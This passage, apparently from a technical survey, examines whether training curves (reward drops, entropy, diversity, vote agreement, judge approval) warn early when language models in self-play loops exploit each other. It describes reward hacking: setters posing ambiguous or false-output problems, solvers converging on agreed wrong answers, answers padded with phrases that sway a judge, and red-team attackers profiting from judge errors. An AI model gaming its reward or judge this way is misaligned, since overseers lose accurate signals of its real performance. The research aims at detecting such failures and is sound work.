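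A drop in reward can be misread even when the probe has access to the correct answers. In most of the alternating runs, the models kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The drop then shrinks because the answers are right, even though the verifier is still flawed.

It is also hard to know how long to wait for a recovery. When the "python" rule gave a reward only 80% of the time, the Qwen model's accuracy first fell as if it were collapsing, then began to recover after about step 100, so an alarm that marked the run as lost during the fall would have been wrong.

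### How to test the switch drop as a warning

None of these studies tests whether switch drops predict a later fall in held-out performance, and a brief search turned up no other study that does. A suitable experiment could use programming problems with thorough hidden tests, which would stay out of every reward:

1. Train an answerer and a learned judge in alternating phases of 50 steps, in 40 separate runs. In half of the runs, leave one kind of mistake out of the judge's training examples so that it has a known blind spot.
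2. At every switch, test the frozen role against its old and new partners on the same 500 problems. Measure recovery at the end of the next phase.
3. Repeat some runs with one role frozen throughout, to see how much the other's reward moves when its partner isn't learning.
4. Measure held-out accuracy every few steps, and decide in advance how large a fall counts as a failure.
5. Choose the alarm threshold on half of the runs. On the other half, count the failures caught, the false alarms and the lead time.
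6. Compare the results with those from spending the same amount of computation on random audits.

The drops in reward would be easier to measure with phases of 50 steps than with very short phases. Longer phases don't necessarily harm training. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured attack success on HarmBench at 6.0% when they switched roles every step and 4.9% when they switched every ten steps, a difference within the spread between runs. They didn't test phases as long as 50 steps.

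With 256 answers per step, a 50-step phase produces 12,800 answers, so 1,000 test answers per switch would add about 8% to that total. Each drop would have a standard error of about 3 points, compared with about 8 points for the 65 tasks in *FORK*. The number of runs is a bigger constraint. If ten runs in the second half fail and the alarm catches eight, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%.

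Some of the runs should reward both roles for agreeing, so that the roles can share a flaw. An alarm that goes off when reward drops sharply would probably miss those runs. An alarm that goes off when reward doesn't drop might catch them, but it could also go off in healthy runs where the judge has nothing left to learn.

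## Do changes in entropy and diversity give a warning?

A sharp change in entropy often means training is becoming unstable, and a loss of diversity means a model has started to repeat itself. Either can happen when no role is exploiting another, and a model can learn an exploit while its entropy hardly changes. Most of the evidence comes from single models trained on tasks with automatic checks, where entropy tends to change at the same time as reward, not before it.

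### How training changes entropy

The entropy of a next-token distribution $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. If a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, it falls to 0.22 nats. The policy entropy curve averages this quantity over the token positions in a batch of answers.

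Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens it reinforces. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, estimate the effect of one update as

$$\widehat{\Delta H} = -\eta \rho A\left[p_s \ln p_s - \sum_j p_j^2 \ln p_j + H(p)\left(p_s - \sum_j p_j^2\right)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the token that the model wrote, $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is the step size. The ratio $\rho$ compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. In the three-token example, with $\rho = 1$, the formula gives:

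| Update | Change in entropy |
|---|---|
| Reward the likely token (0.7, $A = 1$) | $-0.14\eta$ |
| Reward the unlikely token (0.1, $A = 1$) | $+0.32\eta$ |
| Punish the likely token (0.7, $A = -1$) | $+0.14\eta$ |
| Punish the unlikely token (0.1, $A = -1$) | $-0.32\eta$ |

If every token had the same advantage, these effects would cancel out on average. Entropy falls when likely tokens also tend to get higher rewards, which is common because a trained model's most likely token is often a good one.

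Verma (2026) explains in a practitioner's book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, that a feedback loop can follow. The model concentrates on what has worked, so it tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, which makes it concentrate further. Eventually, all the answers in a group get the same reward and learning stops. The experiments by Bailey and colleagues include an example from a multi-role loop, in which the nearly deterministic solver left its problem-setter without a learning signal.

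Entropy rises when training rewards unlikely tokens or punishes likely ones. Engineers can also raise it by giving the model a bonus for being uncertain. Verma tried this on an agent that answers questions by searching. With a small bonus, the entropy still fell, with a large one, the agent wrote incoherent text, and no fixed setting worked for a whole run.

### Does entropy rise before reward falls?

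YSS and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics and question answering, under settings where training was known to collapse. They say a run collapses at step $t$ if reward falls below half its value at $t$ within the next 50 steps and then stays below that level for at least 10 steps in a row. Their four main runs collapsed at around steps 160, 200, 360 and 600. In all four, entropy rose sharply at about the time of the collapse.

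The definition dates a collapse to the start of the fall in reward, so a rise in entropy at that moment could still come up to 50 steps before reward has halved. But YSS and colleagues don't measure any such lead and describe the rise as accompanying the collapse.

The high correlations in their paper are between the entropy measured up to the collapse and a running total of the changes that the formula predicted. The Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, ranged from 0.756 to 0.951, and the Pearson correlations, which measure how close the relationship is to a straight line, ranged from 0.518 to 0.942. The formula therefore tracks entropy fairly well, but the correlations don't measure how well entropy predicts reward. The running total also began to rise at about the same time as entropy, so it wouldn't have given an earlier warning.

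YSS and colleagues then changed the entropy directly. When they skipped the updates that the formula predicted would raise entropy most, training stayed stable in all four settings for as long as they ran it. When they also skipped the updates predicted to lower entropy most, all four runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. On one mathematics dataset, for example, the collapse came at about step 250 instead of step 500. Making fewer updates was therefore not enough to explain the benefit, and rising entropy probably contributes to the collapse. (In BigGAN, by contrast, holding down the growing singular values did not prevent collapse.)

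Since they chose settings that collapse, their experiments can't show how often entropy jumps in a healthy run. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, give some idea of this. They trained agents on two tasks that take many steps, household chores in a text-based world and shopping on a simulated website. Entropy often went through repeated cycles with three phases:

1. Entropy falls as the agent learns the required format for its actions.
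2. Entropy shoots up, which they call an eruption.
3. Entropy subsides as the agent settles on successful behaviour again, and the conditions for the next eruption return.

They trace the eruptions to interference between successful and failed attempts. To the model, the two kinds look much alike internally, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely also makes similar successful ones less likely. For a group of attempts with advantages $A_j$, the average log-probability changes in proportion to

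$$\sum_j A_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ measures how strongly the update for attempt $j$ also affects the rest of the group. Suppose that two successes have $A = 1$ and $c = 2$, while two failures have $A = -1$ and $c = 3$. The sum is −2, so the group as a whole becomes less likely, and the probability it loses spreads to other kinds of output. This extra variety reduces the interference, which is why entropy comes back down.

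During eruptions, reward often stopped improving or fell, and the agents repeated sentences and chose product features that were not on the page. In one run, with a 1-billion-parameter model on the shopping task, an eruption came before reward fell to zero, but the paper doesn't report how many steps earlier.

That run was the only one of eight standard shopping runs to end with no successes. The other seven finished with success rates of 63% to 77%. Li and colleagues found eruptions across models, tasks and training algorithms, so an alarm triggered by every eruption would probably go off in many runs that end well.

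Some of the damage remained after entropy returned to normal. An attempt full of repeated sentences still earned full reward if it reached the right result, so training reinforced the repetition. An engineer watching entropy could wrongly conclude that the outputs had recovered.

### Does entropy fall before performance does?

In the first version of Verma's search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Answers to the same question became more alike, the reward spread within groups shrank, and learning stalled. Verma warns that reward can look flat but acceptable while this happens. The book gives logged entropy values for the start and end of the fall, but the curve between them is interpolated, so it can't show when an alarm would have triggered.

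Verma also says that, as a general rule, training dashboards show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. For entropy, Verma suggests an alarm when it stays below 0.10 nats for about ten steps in a row. Other signs include a vanishing reward spread, a KL divergence above about 0.5 and spikes in the gradient norm.

The rule is useful advice from someone who has debugged many runs, but weak evidence. The book doesn't report how many runs the rule is based on or how often the same signs appeared in runs that went well. The 30 to 100 steps are also the lead time before reward falls, but for exploitation the relevant lead time is the one before held-out performance falls.

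Verma's later results show why low entropy alone can't be enough for an alarm. In a more stable version of the search agent, entropy drifted down from around 0.73 nats toward 0.64 by step 750. Over the last 250 of those steps, the agent's accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. The book recommends stopping a run for low entropy only if the reward spread has also collapsed and held-out scores have stopped improving. The rule is sensible, but it relies on held-out tests, and an early warning is supposed to come before those tests show a problem.

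A count of the agent's actions may have given an earlier sign. In several failed versions of the search agent, the number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 steps before reward fell. As a rule of thumb, Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number as a warning.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) reports a more systematic test. Aphale and Liu trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked solutions, for 1 to 5.8 passes through the data, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over three runs. "Best score" is the highest chance during reinforcement learning that at least one of ten attempts solved a held-out problem.

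| Passes through the data | Entropy before reinforcement learning | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.481 |

Lower starting entropy was associated with worse results (Spearman correlation 0.69). Engineers can measure entropy before reinforcement learning begins, so they can use it to forecast which models may learn badly, but it doesn't identify when a run starts to go wrong.

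Entropy and performance fell together during training. In one run of the model with 5.8 passes, the score dropped from 0.527 to 0.176 between steps 50 and 200, while entropy fell by 62%. Aphale and Liu propose an alarm based on how far entropy falls between steps 10 and 150. But this model's score had already peaked at step 50, when they first measured it, so the full measurement, which ends at step 150, would have come too late.

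The model couldn't recover because of starvation. By step 200, only 2% of its attempts succeeded, so the chance that all eight attempts in a group would fail was $0.98^8$, or about 85%. Once the success rate drops below 8.3%, all eight attempts fail in more than half of groups.

The same entropy threshold doesn't work for other models. A second, larger coding model had a starting entropy of 0.185 after 5.8 passes, lower than that of the smaller model's best version. It still reached a score of 0.888, because it solved enough problems for most groups to contain both successes and failures. Aphale and Liu say their cutoffs apply only to the first model.

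### Varied words can hide repeated content

Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, which is different from the variety of ideas in the finished text. Imagine two models that write 100-token stories:

- The first picks one of eight plots with its opening token, then writes the rest with certainty. Its average entropy is $\ln 8 / 100$, or about 0.02 nats per token.
- The second always tells the same plot but chooses between two synonyms at every token. Its average entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per token.

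The second model has more than 30 times the token entropy of the first but only one plot, so an engineer who watched token entropy would worry about the first model instead of the second.

*R-Diverse* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls "diversity illusion", in loops with a problem-setter and a solver. In one form, the setter's problems differ within each batch but return to the same types in later batches. For example, a setter could alternate between batches of varied geometry and varied probability problems. In the other form, the problems look different but need nearly the same reasoning, such as a sum about apples reworded as a sum about trains. The paper attributes the fading of early gains as self-play continues to this illusion. Its remedy compares new problems with a memory of old ones and judges variety by the skills a problem requires.

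### Attackers that repeat themselves

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measured a loss of content diversity in attackers too. It followed a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 24 iterations. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and earned a reward only when a separate judge model decided that an attack had succeeded. The study compared three set-ups: a learning defender, a frozen defender, and a learning defender with the attacker's learning rate halved.

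Diversity retention is calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 0.5 means half the original spread is left. "Success" is the share of attacks that worked against the untrained defender.

| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
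|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

A learning defender seems to have delayed the attackers' loss of diversity but not prevented it. By iteration 24, attackers had lost about the same amount whether the defender was learning or frozen.

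The comparison is limited because each set-up had only one run. The learning-defender and frozen-defender runs were identical in design until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three earlier runs with learning defenders, each from a different random seed, in which retention at iteration 12 was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Retention in the frozen-defender run was well below all three, so the delay is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

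Success rose before diversity fell. At iteration 8 with the learning defender, at least one attack in eight worked for 92% of requests, while retention was 1.105, slightly above its starting level. The most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11, but in 83% to 88% in iterations 21 to 24.

Some measures of diversity did not show this change. A measure of how many three-word phrases the attacks shared stayed within 4% of its initial value throughout, because even similar attacks rarely use exactly the same phrases. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the mix of strategies became more balanced while attacks that used the same strategy grew more alike. The attacks also grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, so adjusting for length raised final retention with the learning defender from 0.552 to 0.68.

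A diversity alarm would also have to allow for reversals. In Tava's first run, retention fell to 0.66, recovered to 0.83 two updates later and then fell again. In all three runs, the attacks became more successful overall as they became less varied. Neither study scored its held-out tests, so they can't show whether the loss of diversity came before any drop in held-out performance.

### Why these signs are weak evidence of exploitation

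Training reward falls in the collapses that YSS and colleagues record, but when one role exploits another, the exploiting role's training reward rises. A signal that accompanies collapse therefore has no obvious connection to exploitation. An engineer can also see that reward has halved without measuring entropy.

Many of the entropy changes above happened without exploitation. The coding model lost entropy while training on rewards from unit tests, but its problem was a lack of successes to learn from. The shopping agents' entropy eruptions came from interference between similar attempts. An exploitation alarm based on entropy alone would have been false in both cases.

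It is just as easy to miss real exploitation, because it may barely change average entropy. Suppose an answerer writes 200-token answers with an average entropy of 0.30 nats, then learns to add "I have checked this twice" because its judge scores answers with that phrase higher. If the sentence adds six tokens, each predicted with near certainty, average entropy falls only to 0.29. Normal variation between batches could easily hide that change, even if the judge now accepts every wrong answer.

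In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case of this kind, though their evidence is weak. They prepared three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, which differed in how strongly preliminary training held them to their original behaviour. They then trained each version on scores from three learned reward models and tested its mathematics separately. Their measure of damage from reward hacking was 31 for the least constrained version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most constrained. Entropy was between about 0.81 and 0.82 nats in all three versions before the training on reward-model scores, and changed by no more than about 0.004 during that training.

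The paper attributes the hacking to low entropy, but that explanation is hard to accept when the differences are this small. The damage measure also has problems. It adds up the periods when the reward models' scores, relative to their starting level, exceeded true performance on the same scale. The difference was negative for most of training and reached −3 million in one version, which suggests that the scaling is unstable. With only three versions to compare, the results show at most that entropy can look the same in runs with very different measured damage.

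Engineers compute entropy and diversity from the training record, so in a loop without true labels the limit that Moya and colleagues proved applies to both. The attacker studies have a similar problem in practice. An attacker will repeat an attack that works, whether it has found a real weakness in the defender or a phrase that fools the judge. Tava lists both as possible reasons why some attacks succeeded more often than others, but neither people nor a second judge checked the successes.

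Repetition does make such a check quicker. When more than 80% of an attacker's output starts with the same four words, an engineer can sample 50 attacks with that opening that the judge marked successful and have someone read the defender's replies. If nearly all the replies are harmful, the attacker has found a weakness in the defender, but if half are harmless, the attacker is earning much of its reward from the judge's mistakes.

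## What do the curves show when a problem-setter games its solver?

When a problem-setter games its solver, the usual training curves can look healthy. Rewards stay high, and the solver may even get more problems it can learn from. The share of problems that are valid and the share of the solver's training answers that are correct do show signs of trouble, but standard software doesn't log them, and engineers need an outside check to measure either one. Both shares fell in failing runs, but nobody has tracked them against held-out performance closely enough to know how much earlier they fall.

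### Seven combinations of rewards and filters

In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the setter writes a short Python function and an input for it, and the solver predicts what the function will print. Running the function gives the true answer, so the researchers could compare rewards that use it with rewards that don't.

The solver writes 16 answers to each problem. Its truth-based reward is 1 for an answer that matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. Its agreement reward is the share of the 16 answers that are the same as the one being scored, so if ten answers are the same, each of them earns 10/16 even if they are wrong.

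The setter's reward is one minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. In one version, an attempt succeeds if it matches the real output, and in the other, if it matches the output the setter claimed. In the second version, the setter can cheat by claiming a false output, because even a perfect solver then appears to fail and the setter gets the maximum reward.

A filter runs each problem's program twice and admits the problem to training only if the program finishes and prints the same thing both times. With the filter off, every problem in a readable format gets in. The last column of the table comes from a repeat of the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program outputs exactly one integer.

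| Filter | Setter's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Truth | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Truth | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Setter's claim | Truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
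| Off | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, runs learned under every combination of rewards, including the one in which neither reward used the truth. With the filter off, every Python run ended near zero.

Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed for a different reason than solvers rewarded for agreement. In Python, when the reward was for correct answers, the setter filled the training pool with programs whose output depends on details such as random ordering or how decimals are displayed, so the solver had nothing it could learn to predict. The tiny language doesn't allow such programs, and solvers trained in it with the same reward stayed close to their starting accuracy. Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse in both languages, so the quirks of Python can't explain their collapse.

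### Why agreement becomes a false target

Suppose the setter poses a program that crashes, so it has no correct output. Ten of the solver's 16 attempts answer "0" and the other six all give different answers. Each "0" earns 0.63 and each of the others 0.06. Under GRPO, the advantages are about +0.77 and −1.29, so the update makes "0" more likely. Eventually all 16 attempts answer "0" and earn full reward. All the advantages are then zero, so the reward no longer pushes the solver to change its answer.

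In the two Python runs with agreement rewards and no filter, the reward-truth gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver got nearly full reward with almost no right answers. The setter earns one minus the solver's accuracy. This implies that its reward was also high, at least in the run where that reward used the truth, so both reward curves would have looked excellent to an engineer.

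The collapse came sooner when the setter's reward used the truth. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a setter writes cleaner programs, which help the solver settle on a common answer, but the evidence for this is mixed. They also argue that ambiguous problems are the easiest to agree on, and in the tiny language the truth-based setter's run ended with higher accuracy than the other run (0.38 against 0.18).

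He and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a solver that earns a reward whenever it gives the majority answer. Let $p$ be the probability of that answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty on moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the current reward, the new probability would be

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 0.30 rises to 0.54, then 0.76, then 0.90. Real updates move in the same direction but cover only part of that distance each time. In a test on four problems, each problem's most common answer stayed the same throughout, starting with 7% to 15% of the votes and reaching more than 98% by step 50.

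The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. When He and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 mathematics problems this way, it initially did as well as a model trained on true answers. Then its reward kept rising while the accuracy of those rewards and the held-out scores fell. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse to around step 1,000.

The reward curve doesn't distinguish a collapse into reward hacking from a harmless run. With 32 training problems, the votes soon became almost unanimous, but the model kept its accuracy and held-out performance did not collapse. Runs with 512 or more problems consistently ended in reward hacking. The KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and was about twice as high with 512. This difference is real but too small to set a threshold that would work for other models.

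### What happens when a few invalid problems get through

Pu and colleagues also tested filters that let through a fixed share of invalid programs. They ran the combination with no truth in either reward at seven leak rates. A 5% leak widened the reward-truth gap from 0.16 to 0.44 but barely changed accuracy on new problems of the same kind (0.668, against 0.674 with no leak). Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

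With a 5% leak, the share of training problems that are invalid depends on how many of the setter's programs are invalid. If nine out of ten were invalid, for example, letting through 5% of the invalid programs and all of the valid ones would make 31% of the training pool invalid.

Part of the jump in the gap between reward and accuracy may come from programs that crash. Such a program has no right output, so if the solver's attempts at it all agree, they add to reward but can't add to accuracy. The gap could then widen even if the solver remained just as good at valid programs, which would explain why test accuracy barely moved.

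With a 40% leak, the model scored 0.329 on the broader mix of tests, slightly above its score of 0.313 before training. The run with no leak reached 0.619, so the leak had removed nearly all the benefit of training. Comparing the model only with its starting point would have hidden this damage.

Each leak rate is a separate run, so the order across leak rates isn't an order in time. The run with a 5% leak had a wide gap and good test accuracy late in training, so an alarm set at 0.4 would have gone off falsely. Calculating the gap also requires the true answers, which are easy to get only in cases like this one, where anyone can run the programs, and not for essays or long informal proofs.

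The run closest to a time course used the strict filter for 150 steps and then switched to a 5% leak. Until step 400, its accuracy kept up with that of a run that stayed on the strict filter. By step 450 it had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run, and at step 500 the figures were 0.481 and 0.686. The damage became visible 250 to 300 steps after the leak began. If the gap had widened soon after the switch, it could have given more than 200 steps of warning, but Pu and colleagues don't report the gap for this run.

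The delayed leak also did much more harm than the same leak present from the start, which left accuracy at 0.668. The timing may explain the difference, or results at this leak rate may vary a lot between runs.

The two reward formulas suggest a rough check that doesn't require knowing the true answers. When the setter's reward depends on its own claimed outputs, both rewards can be near 1 only if the solver's attempts agree with each other but not with the setter. At least one role must then be wrong on most problems. The check can't identify which one, so it would also go off if the setter claimed false outputs and the solver got them right. It would miss any mistake that both roles share, which is a serious weakness when one model plays both roles.

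One logged curve, the share of the setter's output that entered the training pool, did change with the leak rate. It was below 1% late in the strict-filter run and about as low at every leak rate up to 20%. It rose only in runs that had already collapsed, so a growing supply of usable problems was a late sign of trouble here.

### When more solvable problems mean worse ones

The supply of problems was also misleading in the experiments by Bailey and colleagues. Their setter writes each problem to help the solver work toward a theorem it has not yet proved, from a fixed list of 3,323. A model called the guide provides the quality score in the setter's reward, rating how relevant the problem is to that theorem and how clearly it is stated. Bailey and colleagues also ran the loop without the guide, so that the setter's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded.

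Without the guide, the setter produced far more problems that the solver could solve and learn from, so the curve looks like progress. But after about 4 million generated outputs, over 80% of the problems had a conclusion of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the theorems on the list, and the average conclusion had grown to nearly ten times the length of those on the list.

A likely reason is that a proof of any one alternative proves the whole statement. If a setter hides one provable claim among several difficult or irrelevant ones, the solver will find it occasionally, and the setter's reward is highest for problems with a low but non-zero success rate. Lean accepts the proof because it is correct, but the solver learns little from it that helps with the original theorem.

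The harm was small. In curves fitted to the results, the long-run share of theorems solved was 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. The fitted value for the main run varied by 1.1% when the researchers randomly left out half the data, and by 1.6% when they left out the last 30%, so the difference is barely larger than the uncertainty. The loop with the guide was ahead at every point in training, which is better evidence of a difference.

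The number of solvable problems was also a poor guide to progress in two other variants. When Bailey and colleagues froze the setter, the number fell as the solver mastered the kinds of problem the setter could write. That loop did worse than both versions with a learning setter, even though a frozen setter can't learn to game its reward. When they let the setter write problems without a target theorem, it wrote many difficult ones, but the solver did no better than one trained without a setter.

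The outcome measure is the share of theorems that the solver has proved at least once, which can never fall. Exploitation therefore shows up only as slower growth, which is hard to notice without a better run to compare with. An alarm defined by how far ahead it warns of a fall in performance would have no fall to predict.

Once someone knows about this exploit, they can track it without labels by counting the word "or" in the theorems. But Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's scoring rules by reading the problems from a long trial run and noting their flaws. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a similar drift toward needlessly complicated theorems in two earlier systems, STP and Minimo. The length of the setter's problems is therefore worth logging, although a healthy setter may also write longer problems as its solver improves.

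### How a solver that stops varying starves its setter

Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with CISPO, which compares answers within a group, as GRPO does. This made the solver nearly deterministic, which left the setter with little reward. If each of eight attempts has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all eight end the same way is less than 1%. If the solver's entropy is low and each attempt has a 99% chance of success, or a 99% chance of failure, that chance rises to about 92%. Almost every problem then earns the setter zero reward, whatever its quality.

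The complete loop ended up solving essentially the same share of theorems as a solver trained alone with CISPO, so the setter added nothing. The researchers avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time. Entropy then stayed stable, and the setter learned to write problems with a range of success rates.

In this case an ordinary training curve, entropy, did point to the problem. Engineers could also log the share of the setter's problems that earn no reward, which measures reward starvation more directly. Neither curve would have revealed the lists of alternatives, because those earned the setter plenty of reward.

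### Why ambiguous questions paid so well in R-Zero

In R-Zero, a loop for mathematics questions in ordinary language, no program checks the questions or the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the training label. The setter's reward is highest when half of the attempts give that answer, on the theory that such questions are neither too easy nor too hard. A penalty discourages questions with similar wording.

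This reward is flawed because it can favor ambiguous questions. For example, the answer to "How many three-digit codes can you make from 1, 2 and 3?" is 27 if digits can repeat and 6 if they can't. If the solver's attempts split evenly between the two readings, the setter gets the highest possible reward for a badly written question.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter, which keeps only questions on which 30% to 80% of attempts agree, lowered the share further, to 27.6% of the questions that passed it in round five. The filter discards clear questions that the solver answers consistently, but the question about codes would pass.

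To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The two solvers did about equally well at first, then diverged. Their final averages on seven mathematics tests were 46.5 with the original set and 49.9 with the repaired one. The untrained model scored 46.2, so training on the original set brought almost no lasting benefit.

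Over a full run of R-Zero, the average score on those tests peaked at 49.1 in round three and fell to 34.6 by round ten, when only 2.1% of the solver's majority answers to valid questions were correct. The agreement curve couldn't have shown this clearly, because the setter's reward pushes agreement toward one half and the filter discards questions outside its range. Average agreement on the training questions therefore stays between 30% and 80% even if every answer is wrong.

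The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of training questions in round one and 69% in round five. The penalty on similar wording missed much of this repetition because it split the most common type into 22 groups. Mishra (2026) points out in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* that the penalty also compares questions only within a batch, so it doesn't catch repeats from earlier rounds.

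Li and colleagues then taught the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed, using about 1,900 questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. They made these judgments part of the setter's reward. At least 94% of the setter's questions were valid from round four onward, and the test average peaked at 51.9 in round ten.

The share of "INVALID" answers could serve as a warning curve that needs no further labels during training, but it would be noisy. On labelled test questions, the round-ten solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its reported accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. The solver is also still learning, so the curve could move because the solver had started rejecting more or fewer questions of the same quality.

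### How fast the solver's own labels go bad

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of majority votes over several rounds of a similar loop with an 8-billion-parameter model. In each round, the solver answered each of 200 questions from the setter 12 times. Another model proposed reference answers, and people checked and corrected them. The majority vote was right on 83% of questions after the first round and 65% after the fifth.

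Two remedies raised the round-five figure. The first keeps a record of the solver's recurring mistakes and has the setter write questions that target them, which raised the figure to 72%. The second also discards any question whose most common answer has less than 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, which raised it to 75%. This vote rule would remove the question about codes, because its two answers get similar support.

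These figures can't be compared directly with the held-out results, because the two curves come from different set-ups. The held-out results come from a loop that used the vote rule but not the mistake record. Its score on five mathematics tests peaked at 69.5% in round three and slipped only to 69.0% by round five. An 18-point fall in the accuracy of its labels by then would have been an impressive early warning, but that fall occurred in a loop without the vote rule. The questions also seem to change from round to round, and harder questions alone could lower the accuracy of the votes.

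Engineers could log the ratio between the top two answers during training, since calculating it doesn't require true labels. Wei and colleagues use it only to select questions and don't test it as an alarm. It would fail as an alarm in the collapse that He and colleagues describe, where the votes become nearly unanimous and the top answer's lead keeps growing as accuracy falls.

### Can engineers predict when a model will collapse?

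He et al. propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step. They train a model on its own majority votes, under settings that make it fail quickly, and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are accurate. For seven models, this happened at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from later training with correct answers.

The collapse step is useful for choosing which model to train. Finding it for all seven models took less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train them all with true rewards. It can't serve as an alarm because a model has to fail completely before it can be measured. It also varies widely between models, which suggests that an alarm based on the number of steps would need separate tuning for each one.

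The measure requires true answers, although the paper describes it as needing none, because a reward's accuracy is defined as its agreement with the reward the true answer would give. The experiments also used fixed questions. In a loop like R-Zero, the setter changes the questions as the solver learns, which could make the collapse come earlier or later.

Some signs of collapse are visible without labels, but they depend on how the reward measures confidence. When He and colleagues rewarded the total probability of an answer, the model's answers became very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average entropy, the model repeated itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. An alarm for short answers would therefore miss the repetition.

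### Which quantity moved first?

| Loop | What got worse | Timing | Outside check needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs with a leaky filter | Gap between agreement and accuracy | Opened at a lower leak rate than the one that ruined test scores; order in time unknown | Yes |
| Lean theorems without a guide | Problems became long lists of alternatives | As the number of solvable problems rose | Only to discover the pattern |
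| Lean theorems with a nearly deterministic solver | Solver's entropy | As the setter's reward dried up | No |
| R-Zero | Share of valid questions | Fell between rounds one and five; test scores peaked in round three | Yes |
| Loop with 200 checked questions per round | Accuracy of majority votes | Fell over five rounds; no test scores from the same set-up | Yes |
| Majority votes on fixed questions | Accuracy of rewards | Fell during the same stretch of training as test scores | Yes |

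None of these results establishes how much advance warning the curves would give. R-Zero comes closest, but the validity figures for its first and fifth rounds fall on either side of the peak in test scores, so they don't show whether most of the decline in validity came before the peak. Almost a quarter of the questions were invalid even in the first round, when the solver was still improving, so an alarm would have to detect a drop in validity from that starting level.

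A small audit could detect a fall as large as R-Zero's. If an auditor checked 50 randomly chosen questions in each of two rounds, the difference between the shares of valid questions would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the actual drop was 37 points. Wei and colleagues found an 18-point drop in the accuracy of majority votes, which is only about twice the standard error for samples of that size, so an auditor would need around 200 questions per round to measure it with confidence. The setter's output is also a good place to start an audit because checking whether a question makes sense is often easier than solving it.

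## What do the curves show when a model games its judge?

When a model games its judge, the judge's approval rises while the accuracy of the answers may barely change, so an alarm triggered by falling accuracy may never go off. Approval often levels off early, answers become much shorter or longer, and the judge's scores can bunch together. Engineers can see all of these changes without an audit, but genuine learning can also cause each of them.

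### A judge that passed 94% of answers when 20% were right

The grade-school mathematics experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* used one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, as both answerer and judge. Each round of training had three steps:

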